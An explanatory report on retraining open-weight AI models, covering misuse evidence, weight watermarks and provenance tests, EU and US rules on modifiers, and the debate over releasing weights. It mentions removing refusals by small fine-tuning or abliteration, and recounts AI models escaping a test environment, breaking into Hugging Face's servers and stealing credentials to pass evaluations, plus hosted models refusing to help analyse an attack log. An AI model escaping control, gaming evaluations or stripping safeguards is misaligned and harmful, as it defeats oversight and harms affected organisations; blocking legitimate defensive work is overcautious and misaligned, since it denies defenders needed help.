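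These findings are stronger evidence of harm than download counts, because analysts looked at the images and the images themselves are illegal. The findings come from one forum and cover only images that analysts could recognise as AI-generated, so they don't measure the total number of such images. Analysts also usually can't tell from an image which model made it, so the counts don't show how many came from retrained models.

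### A military use against the licence

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutions under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a Llama model with 13 billion weights for military use. They intended the model to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company said any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised.

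The researchers had trained the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a small dataset for a language model. If each record were 500 tokens long, one LoRA pass over them would take about 14 hours on the clinic's gaming card. Neither the amount of data nor the computing would have been an obstacle for an army.

Reuters learned of the project from papers the researchers had published. The papers show that the licence didn't stop the researchers from adapting the model, but they don't show that the military put it into service. An army that wanted to keep such a project secret could choose not to publish.

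### Thin evidence on text models and violence

Researchers have documented little violence connected with the thousands of text models without safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups used the models in its study, apart from one extremist chatbot. NPR mentions a person in a chat room supporting the Islamic State group who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, but the claim is unverified. It also mentions a user of a cybercrime forum who recommended abliteration software to someone planning scam calls, though that person may not have followed the advice.

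This could mean that the models add little to what such people can already do, or that they leave few traces. The available observations don't show which explanation is right.

### Marks hidden in the weights

The developer of a model may want to show that a retrained copy came from it. One method is a watermark, a pattern that the developer puts into the model before release. Some watermarks mark the model's text as it is generated, but these depend on separate software that the user can switch off. Watermarks in the weights are more durable. The developer can train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern to the weights directly.

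A simplified example shows how a faint pattern can still be detectable. Suppose the developer picks a secret list of +1s and −1s, one for each weight, and moves every weight very slightly up or down to match. To test a suspect model, it calculates

z = Σ rᵢxᵢ / (σ√n)

Here xᵢ is a weight in the suspect model, rᵢ is the secret +1 or −1 for that position, σ is the typical size of a weight and n is the number of weights. In an unmarked model, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, and z almost always falls between −4 and 4. If the developer moved each of 1 billion weights by 0.1% of the typical size, z would be about 32, far too high to be a coincidence.

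The weight changes from retraining on letters or military dialogue should be unrelated to the secret pattern, so they would hardly affect this sum. Casper and colleagues report that some marks in weights resist removal well but do not withstand a sophisticated attack that combines several kinds of modification. Watermarks in a model's output are more fragile. In tests that Casper and colleagues cite, they could become undetectable after quantisation, fine-tuning or merging.

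If someone trains a new network to imitate the old one's answers, a process called distillation, no mark in the old weights carries over, because the new weights have a different origin. The new network can still pick up many of the same abilities.

A watermark can show that a model descends from a marked file, but not who retrained it, because everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same mark. A developer that licenses a model to a few customers could give each copy its own mark and find out whose copy leaked.

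### Tests for a shared ancestor

Developers can also compare two models without having marked either one. A fine-tuned network's weights stay close to those of the model it was tuned from, while networks that start from different random weights end up with weights that don't match position by position, even if they learn the same task.

The clinic's adapter would leave especially clear evidence. Even after the clinic merged it into the weights, the difference between each new matrix and the original would be

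W′ − W = (α/r)BA

At rank 16, this difference has at most 16 independent directions, apart from rounding errors, whereas the difference between two unrelated 4,096 by 4,096 matrices would normally have 4,096. The merged file looks like any other on its own, but anyone who also has the original model could recognise that the file was made from it.

More general tests estimate how likely two independently trained models are to be as similar as the pair in question. A very low probability is good evidence of a shared origin, but it doesn't show which model came first or whether both descend from a third. One clue to the order, cited by Laufer and colleagues, is that models with larger weights tend to be higher up in a family tree.

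*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test for longer chains, which picks out a model's ancestors from a list of candidates. In one setup, the list contained the model's parent, its grandparent and eight unrelated models. The models tested had fewer than 3 billion weights, and their uploaders had declared which models they were derived from. The researchers could check the results against these declarations, but the results don't show how well the test would work if someone tried to hide a model's origin.

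Each round of training moves the weights further from the ancestor's. A short run like the clinic's moves them too little to hide the connection. A run approaching the scale of pretraining might hide it, but would cost almost as much as making a new model. Tests that compare weights position by position don't work on distilled models. Merging also complicates testing because, as Casper and colleagues note, existing methods mostly assume a single parent.

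### Rebuilding family trees

Researchers can reconstruct a family tree of models by comparing their weights, without relying on what uploaders declare. Casper and colleagues say this would take millions of comparisons for a site the size of Hugging Face. Comparing 2,500 new repositories a day with 100 common base models would take 250,000 comparisons, and a test that gave a false match once in 10,000 comparisons would wrongly link 25 pairs every day. A platform that automatically removed models on this evidence would regularly remove the wrong ones.

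Developers have shown little public interest in tracing. Casper and colleagues found no mention of a tracing method in the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models from 2025, though some developers may use one without saying so.

A family tree also doesn't show what a model is for. The clinic's model and one that writes scam messages could have the same parent and equally small changes to their weights.

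### Private use

All of these tests require access to a suspect model, and most require its weights. Testers have neither when the model is kept on a private machine, where, as NPR notes, it can run without an internet connection.

Surveys reach some private users. @IT reports that in a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers who were adding AI features to their software used open models. The figure doesn't show how many had retrained them, and people with something to hide are unlikely to answer such a survey honestly.

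Published models are a skewed sample of retrained ones. Hobbyists and companies that want attention have reasons to upload their work, while hospitals with confidential records, fraudsters and intelligence agencies have reasons not to. Nobody knows how large the unpublished share is. Someone can download a model from Hugging Face, retrain it and pass it on by memory stick, and the site's statistics will show only one download of the original.

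## Legal texts: who answers for a model that someone else retrained

A regulator that traced a harmful model to its source would still have to decide whom to hold responsible. The original developer published the weights but had no part in the later training. The person who retrained them may have added only half a percent to the model, and may be anonymous. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications after release as an open question. The European Union has a numerical rule that answers part of that question.

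### What the EU asks of a developer

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It generally counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The clinic's Llama model took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above that threshold.

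The provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative within it. Providers of open-source models need only the copyright policy and the summary, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

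To qualify for this exemption, a provider must publish the weights with information about the model's design and use, charge nothing for them, and let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to ask for permission. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask, so Llama 3.1 isn't open source by this test. The Commission allows a licence to forbid particular dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate to the risk.

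The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can add others. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Training the 405-billion-weight Llama on 15 trillion tokens took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. Training the clinic's model took one fourteenth of the threshold.

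Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also have a model recalled from the market, though for an open-weight model this would only stop the developer from offering the file. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

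### A third of the original computing

The Act has no test for when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider, so the Commission supplied one. Modifiers become providers if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

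A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP instead, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. The clinic can estimate Llama's training compute from the number of weights and training tokens. The table compares the threshold with the LoRA runs calculated earlier.

| Original model | Line for the modifier | Local run | Line divided by run |
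|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's model, original computing known | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 750,000 |
| Clinic's model, if the figure were unknown | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | about 100,000 |
| Trillion-weight model with systemic risk, figure unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | about 1.7 million |

The clinic would have to run its gaming card for about 150 years, or spend about $1 million on rented cards, to cross the first line. That budget isn't enough for larger models. If the trillion-weight model has 50 billion active weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens, its pretraining took 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which puts the line at 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same rental price, $1 million buys less than a sixth of the compute needed to reach that line.

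The few who do cross the threshold take on limited duties. They have to document only their own changes, and their copyright policy and data summary cover only the data they added. If the original model has systemic risk, however, they also take on all the duties for such models.

A modifier who had crossed the threshold would not necessarily avoid responsibility by keeping the model in-house. The European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a service for other people or affects their rights, and writing letters to patients could well qualify. When a model is fine-tuned through the developer's own service, it is less clear who has modified it. The Commission decides this case by case and says that control of the weights may be an important factor, which would point to the developer.

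Responsibility can also pass to another company without any retraining. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its model's distribution and use, but another company builds the model into a product that it sells there, the Commission regards the second company as the model's provider.

### What happens below the line

The Commission deliberately set the threshold high so that people could build on existing models without heavy paperwork. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

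Its reasoning is that a modification of this size should change a model significantly, which is plausible, but much smaller modifications can too. Fine-tuning on ten examples removed most of the refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and abliteration removes refusals without any training.

The guidelines leave the European Commission some room to act on such cases. The one-third figure is only an indicator, and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission could argue that someone who removed the safeguards from a model with systemic risk met that test despite using almost no computing power. The modifier could reply that the Commission's FAQ describes exceeding the one-third threshold as the specific condition for becoming a provider. Neither document is legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

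For models with systemic risk, the original provider probably has to consider small modifications in advance. The Commission shifts responsibility for large modifications away from the original provider because it "cannot reasonably foresee" how they would change the risk. But a provider can easily foresee that someone will remove a model's refusals by retraining it on a handful of examples, since researchers have published the method many times. The provider would therefore have good reason to test retrained versions before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

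The clinic's model is too small for these duties to apply. If a stranger removed its refusals and published the result, the Act's rules for general-purpose models would not require Meta or the stranger to assess how dangerous the modified model was.

Other rules apply to the stranger and to the clinic. The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the products built around models. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, however little computing the change took. The clinic must also follow data protection law when it trains on patient records, and it could be liable for a letter that gives the wrong dose. Fraud is a crime whichever model wrote the message, and AI-generated images of child abuse are illegal in Britain whoever trained the image generator. Most of these laws can be enforced only if someone finds the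 user, and they usually apply only after the harm has happened.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting training into stages.

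SB 53 treats someone who retrains another company's model as a "frontier developer" only if they have used, or intend to use, that much computing themselves. The clinic could therefore fine-tune the largest open-weight model in the world without taking on any duties under the law. The EU's threshold for a modifier depends on the size of the original model, while California's is the same for all models.

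An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. It would have made people who fine-tuned a covered model responsible for their version if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million. Even this lower compute threshold was about 100 million times the compute used in the clinic's run.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so a developer must publish the same report before releasing weights as before opening a hosted service. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights. That security duty doesn't cover weights the developer has deliberately released.

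New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ figure. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model for more than $5 million, which would have included some fairly small ones. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. Illinois has since adopted a frontier safety law, SB 315.

### Bills in Congress

A draft federal law could override all three state laws. Two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released the draft in June 2026. It would bar states from regulating how developers build models. States could still regulate how people use AI, according to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bar would last three years unless Congress renewed it, and that Trahan's office says the frontier safety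 laws of California, New York and Illinois would become a federal matter. General privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws would remain. A clinic that retrains a model would therefore still be subject to most of the state laws it is likely to encounter.

The draft placed its main safety duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and would require them to have an independent audit every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It was more cautious about open weights. Its table of contents lists a report on the security of model weights and open-source software (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft*, 2026).

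Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills and put its safety duties in the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Saxena reports that companies training frontier models would have to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review, while companies that only use other developers' tools would have the lightest duties. A company that retrains someone else's model doesn't clearly fit either description, so its duties would depend on the bill's definitions. In September the bill had still not had a committee hearing.

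In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and a counterterrorism research centre held a closed briefing where House members could try models without safeguards. Representative Gabe Evans told Politico that the models had answered questions about making a nuclear bomb. Another representative, Andy Ogles, said he was frightened by how readily available the software was, according to WXXI News.

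The briefing doesn't seem to have led to a law against making or sharing such models. An earlier U.S. House bill on a related subject, the *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), would only require the Department of Homeland Security to assess each year how terrorists use generative AI. A committee approved it in November 2025.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reports that the bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and whose developers earn at least $500 million a year from them. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

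If the duty covered released copies, it would in effect ban these developers from publishing the weights of their largest models, because no developer can shut those copies down. A duty limited to systems that the developer runs would do nothing about open-weight models.

The newest proposal, the American AI Security Act, was introduced on 10 November 2026. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before first releasing them, and again before deploying them after substantial modifications. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days for its review, which could be extended by another 30. This requirement might cover a company that publishes a heavily retrained model under its own name, but an anonymous uploader is unlikely to submit a model for review.

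Other bills treat open weights as a matter of competition with China. One would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. If that includes derived models, a supplier would need to trace the origin of every model it uses, which is hard when uploaders don't say which model they started from. Another bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

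In July 2026, Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Congress had not agreed on a federal framework, leaving AI to state laws and general statutes. That was still broadly true in mid-November. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to let the government test their most capable models, but MeriTalk notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval. Federal law therefore has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule.

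### China

China's main binding rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures in force since August 2023, apply to whoever offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The amount of retraining doesn't affect who is covered. A company that puts a retrained Qwen model on a public website is responsible for the service. The measures don't cover a hospital that uses the same model internally, though other laws still apply to it.

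TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, provides guidance specific to open-weight models. According to Tse and colleagues, its AI Safety Governance Framework calls on model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules, specify prohibited uses, and tell users what risks and security responsibilities come with a downloaded model. These are recommendations, and they rely on the people who download a model to take those responsibilities seriously.

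### What a licence can forbid

A developer can write its own rules into a licence. The licence for Llama 3.1 forbids uses such as weapons development and military applications. Anyone who publishes a retrained version must include a copy of the licence and start the new model's name with "Llama". Other developers impose far fewer conditions. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that does not limit what people use the model for.

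Normally only the developer can enforce these terms. Someone harmed by a retrained Llama model can't sue over a breach of Meta's licence, because the agreement is between Meta and the user. The developer has to learn of the breach, identify the person responsible and find a court with power over them. The legal basis for a claim may also be unclear, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, which are set by a training program and not a human author. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on contract law, which is a weak basis against someone who got the file from a third party and never accepted the terms.

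A later user may never even see the terms, because, as Tse and colleagues note, uploaders of derived models don't reliably pass them on.

Most publicly known enforcement has not gone to court. Meta sent takedown requests after the LLaMA leak, but these couldn't remove copies people had already saved. The company also has little prospect of enforcing its licence against the Chinese military researchers who adapted a Llama model. Hugging Face removed the version of GLM-5.3 marketed for cyberattacks, which it could do under its own content policy without going to court.

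A licence is more effective against a company with a reputation and assets to protect. The clinic would probably follow Meta's terms, because a dispute would cost it far more than compliance.

### Does it make sense to regulate by computing?

The EU and California both decide who has duties mainly by counting the FLOP used in training. The European Commission argues that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but the most suitable one at present. It combines the number of weights and the amount of training data in one figure, which developers can estimate fairly easily. They know it before a large run starts because they have to reserve the hardware. Few organisations are affected, because 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $43 million at the clinic's rental price.

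A compute threshold works badly for retraining, because the amount of computing is a poor measure of harm. With LoRA on the clinic's model, one pass over ten harmful examples of 500 tokens each takes 4 × 8 billion × 5,000 = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The clinic's harmless run takes 2,000 times as much. A threshold low enough to cover the harmful run would also cover the clinic and nearly everyone else who has fine-tuned a language model.

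Supporters of thresholds can reply that the thresholds are aimed at the original developer, which is easy to identify, can afford thorough tests, and makes the irreversible decision to release the model. This is a good argument for requiring developers to test retrained versions of their largest models before release. But it doesn't help with small models, which are the easiest to retrain at home. Small models can also learn from much larger ones through distillation, and the Commission doesn't count the computing that went into the larger model. The Commission can lower its thresholds as training methods improve, but each reduction would cover more developers whose models pose little risk.

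The main alternative is to regulate models by what they can do, as the FRONTIER Act would. Capability is closer to the danger but harder to measure, and test results depend on how hard the tester tries to bring out dangerous abilities. The EU combines the two approaches. A provider over the 10²⁵ limit can present test results to argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones and should not count as a systemic risk. However, the European Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for taking a model out of this category. This rule makes sense for open-weight models because users can easily remove the safeguards.

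## The dispute over releasing weights, and the estimates behind it

Current laws mostly let developers decide whether to publish weights. In July 2026 that decision became a public dispute in the United States. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose signatories urged the government not to restrict open models.

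Ergocun (2026), in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, counted 25 signatories on the first day. PPC Land, a trade news site, put the number at 77 three days later, and Microsoft closed the list at more than 270. NVIDIA, Meta, Google and OpenAI all signed. Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

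Both sides have money at stake. Many signatories sell chips, rent out computers or build products on models they get for free, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open source competition". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to such charges in an Anthropic post on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that a ban on business use would do nothing about misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

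### Release can't be undone

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made an early case for restriction in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that openly releasing most software and AI had done far more good than harm. But they argued that some near-future models could be dangerous enough that releasing them openly would do more harm than good, and that developers should not publish those models' weights, at least at first.

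Amodei gives the same reasons for thinking that open models may carry more risk than closed ones. He writes that it is "very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their usage" and that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". The letter's signatories concede most of this, writing that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions "are difficult to trace or reverse".

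A developer that wrongly withholds a model can release it a year later, with a year's benefits lost, but it can't undo a wrongful release. Once the weights are public, a single modified copy can serve everyone who lacks the skill to make their own. This is a good argument for waiting as long as the developer expects to learn something by waiting. It is a weaker argument for never releasing the weights, because a clinic that can't send its records to an outside company goes without a model in the meantime.

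The signatories reply that closed models aren't safe either, since "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that examined Amodei's post, finds his worries about cyberattacks credible but says that restricting access won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors. If so, restriction mainly affects people who couldn't otherwise get a comparable model. They far outnumber sophisticated actors, so restriction could still prevent a lot of harm.

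Amodei asks for mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones. The signatories want to avoid "premature restrictions" and prefer protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". So they disagree largely about when evidence is needed. Developers can't recall the copies of an open-weight model once it has caused harm, so waiting for demonstrated harm is less reasonable than it is for a product that the maker can recall.

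A testing rule would also restrict open models more than it seems to. Testing has an effect only if models that fail must stay unpublished. A hosted model could pass because its filters work, but a tester would have to remove an open model's safeguards first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. An open model could therefore fail when an equally capable hosted model passes. Mishcon de Reya warns that limits on access may favour large AI companies.

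### What people gain from holding the weights

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out the case for release in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that open weights give more people the power to decide how a model should behave, and help science, competition and outside scrutiny.

The clinic's private, adapted model illustrates most of these benefits. It also keeps the clinic from being what the letter's signatories call "locked into a single provider", a real danger now that OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service. Amodei agrees that open weights widen access and give customers more control, and that they strengthen competition for at least some uses. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

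The argument that open weights allow more scrutiny is harder to judge. Because outside researchers had the defended weights, they could attack two published defences against retraining, and they found that both could fail. Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model nearly as capable as the best of its day. The signatories go further and compare open weights to open-source software, where many people look for flaws and somebody fixes them.

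This comparison works for accidents but much less well for misuse. A web server's owner installs a security fix because they want to be safe, but if a developer releases a version of a model that won't write malware, someone who wants malware will keep the old copy.

The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have. Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more, and says that "it seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true". In biology, for example, he fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

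Defenders are probably better placed in software, because a fix can reach millions of machines in days. Amodei wants to settle such questions by testing models before release. But tests can only measure how well a model attacks or defends, and the balance between attackers and defenders also depends on how soon hospitals install a fix or how long a vaccine takes.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

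An open-weight model was used to defend against a real attack in the same month. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI system broke into part of the company's servers. The system used a malicious dataset to run code on one of them, then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face first tried to analyse it with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines. Reconstructing the attack took hours instead of the usual days, and the attacker's data and the stolen credentials stayed in-house during the analysis.

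OpenAI later announced that its own closed models had carried out the attack, which an open-weight model helped to investigate. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and were looking for information that would help them pass their evaluations.

The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no outside provider can block. It is weaker evidence for publishing weights to everyone, because a licensed copy on Hugging Face's own servers, without the provider's filters, would have worked as well. A provider could also give verified security teams a hosted version that accepts attack logs. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, says the case "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

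### Marginal risk, step by step

People can misuse almost anything useful, so it isn't enough to show that a criminal could use a released model. Kapoor and colleagues ask how much a release adds to what people can already do:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Their method has six steps. Here is how they might go for GLM-5.2 and ransomware, where criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment.

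1. Name the threat. Someone with modest skills uses GLM-5.2 to break into a hospital's network.
2. Describe the existing risk. Gangs attacked hospitals long before they had language models, using stolen passwords and published tools. They can also try to trick hosted models into helping, or run older open-weight ones.
3. Describe the existing defences. Hospitals install updates, keep backups and watch for intruders. Companies that host models can close suspicious accounts.
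4. Look for evidence of what the model adds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested GLM-5.2 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found it about as good as closed models released some months earlier. The ability was therefore not new, but criminals could now have it without an account that anybody could close.
5. Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk. A hospital's suppliers can use the same model to find holes in their software first. However, hospitals are often slow to install fixes.
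6. State the assumptions. The tests used set tasks and simulated networks, and real hospitals may be easier or harder to attack.

Releasing GLM-5.2's weights adds some risk, probably small for an experienced gang and larger for a beginner, but the size is unknown. A trial could measure it by asking people of modest skill to attack test networks, giving half of the people GLM-5.2 and the other half only the tools available before its release.

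If criminals can easily get past the safeguards on hosted models, GLM-5.2 adds little, because they could already use better models, but it adds a lot more if those safeguards mostly work. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing a release with both existing tools and closed models, but a closed model should count only to the extent that criminals can actually use it.

The method doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open image generators added considerably to the problem of sexual images made without consent. Researchers have since counted tens of thousands of adapters for making pictures of particular people, which supports that judgement.

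### Many small increases

Suppose that 2% of beginners could complete some dangerous task with the tools they have now, and that each new open-weight model raises the figure by one percentage point. A rule says that no release may add more than two points to what is already available. Ten releases in a row would satisfy the rule, and the figure would reach 12%. If Rᵢ is the risk after release number i, the increases add up like this:

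(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R₁₀ − R₉) = R₁₀ − R₀

The rule limits what each release adds but not the total, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Two developers with equally capable models can each say that their own release adds nothing because the other's model is available.

A developer might answer that it controls only its own release, and that holding back one model hardly changes the total if nine competitors are going to publish anyway. That is a fair defence for a single company, but not for a government or a group of developers that could agree on a limit.

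Measuring every release against a fixed date would solve the problem of the moving baseline, but after a few years developers would be blamed for abilities that everyone had long had, and any improvement in defences would be ignored. A regulator would do better to use both measures, judging from marginal risk whether stopping a particular release would help, and from the total whether the overall situation is still acceptable. Tse and colleagues accept that small increases can add up, and recommend that developers regularly review whether the trend calls for a different threshold, but they don't say how large a total would be too much.

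### Lower thresholds and slower releases

Between publishing everything and publishing nothing, a developer can set stricter requirements for a model before releasing it, or release it in stages. Tse and colleagues propose both in their framework. They assess the risk of a release by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what it can do after retraining. They consider the release unacceptable if that combined risk exceeds society's ability to withstand the harm.

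The framework's main conclusion is that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. If a model can guide a beginner through half of a dangerous procedure, a company that hosts it might notice the requests and close the account, but nobody is in a position to notice once the weights are public. The framework gives no numbers, so how much lower the threshold should be is a matter of judgement. The threshold also depends on how well prepared the receiving society is. Since anyone in the world can download published weights, a cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared country.

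The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can fully release green-zone models straight away, but keep red-zone models unpublished until they have re-evaluated them. For a yellow-zone model, a developer can give access to vetted researchers, restrict downloads to approved users, or host the model while deciding whether to release the weights. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't withdraw it, and others have to limit the damage.

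Tse and colleagues also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A release more capable than those models needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only light checks. This spares small developers a lot of work, but a model as capable as today's best would need only light checks once closed models were far enough ahead, even if it were just as dangerous as before.

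Others have proposed similar tiered systems. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiers instead of a choice between open and closed. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, suggests stricter conditions for more advanced systems and, in future, releasing some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. Developers have also adopted parts of the idea. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* commits the company to safety tests, staged releases and support for defenders.

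A staged release gives the developer time to find problems while it can still halt the release, and gives defenders a head start. Its value depends largely on how they use that time. It doesn't prevent misuse after the weights are released, as the version of GLM-5.3 marketed for cyberattacks shows, and it can fail early if the weights leak, as LLaMA's did.

### Whether open release makes loss of control more likely

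Nearly all of this concerns people who misuse models. Another fear is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. Tse and colleagues leave this out of their framework because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

The July break-in fits their view, since the models that escaped were closed and on the developer's own systems. Open weights may even help prevent such events, because some research into how models work internally requires access to the weights.

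Amodei comes closest to a reasoned dissent. He lists "serious alignment problems" (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) among the risks that may be higher for open models, for the same reasons as misuse. He argues this without citing a case. The difference could matter because a company that discovers its hosted model behaves dangerously can switch it off for every customer, whereas if people have built thousands of agents on a published model with the same fault, each of them has to learn about it and act.

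Retraining could add to the problem, because training on a narrow task sometimes makes a model misbehave elsewhere, and nobody checks most retrained models for this. The framework recommends that developers disclose how they monitor a model's hidden reasoning, since a model might form a harmful intention while its answers look fine. Whoever runs a downloaded copy also decides whether to do this monitoring.

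Developers can't observe private copies, so signs of trouble would reach researchers more slowly from open models than from hosted ones. The lack of evidence is therefore only mildly reassuring. A framework meant to be based on evidence can defensibly leave the subject out, as long as nobody reads the omission as a finding that open and hosted models carry the same risk.

### How long open models take to catch up

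If an ability appears first in closed models, defenders have until open models catch up to prepare for unrestricted use of it. Three estimates of that time come from different measurements:

| Estimate | Open models | Compared on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The most capable of any size | An index combining many tests | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Those that run on one gaming card | General tests of knowledge and reasoning | 6 to 12 months |
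| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |

Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks progress in AI. Its estimate that open models trail closed ones by four months is an average for the period since January 2026, and individual models can be further behind. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. The scores are also uncertain, and the interval for Kimi K2.6, from 148 to 159, is wider than the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models.

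That gap in points makes open models look weaker than the lag in months does. Epoch AI compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. One possible reason is that closed models advance in jumps. Just after a jump, an open model may score far below the new closed model even though it matches the previous best one and is only a few months behind.

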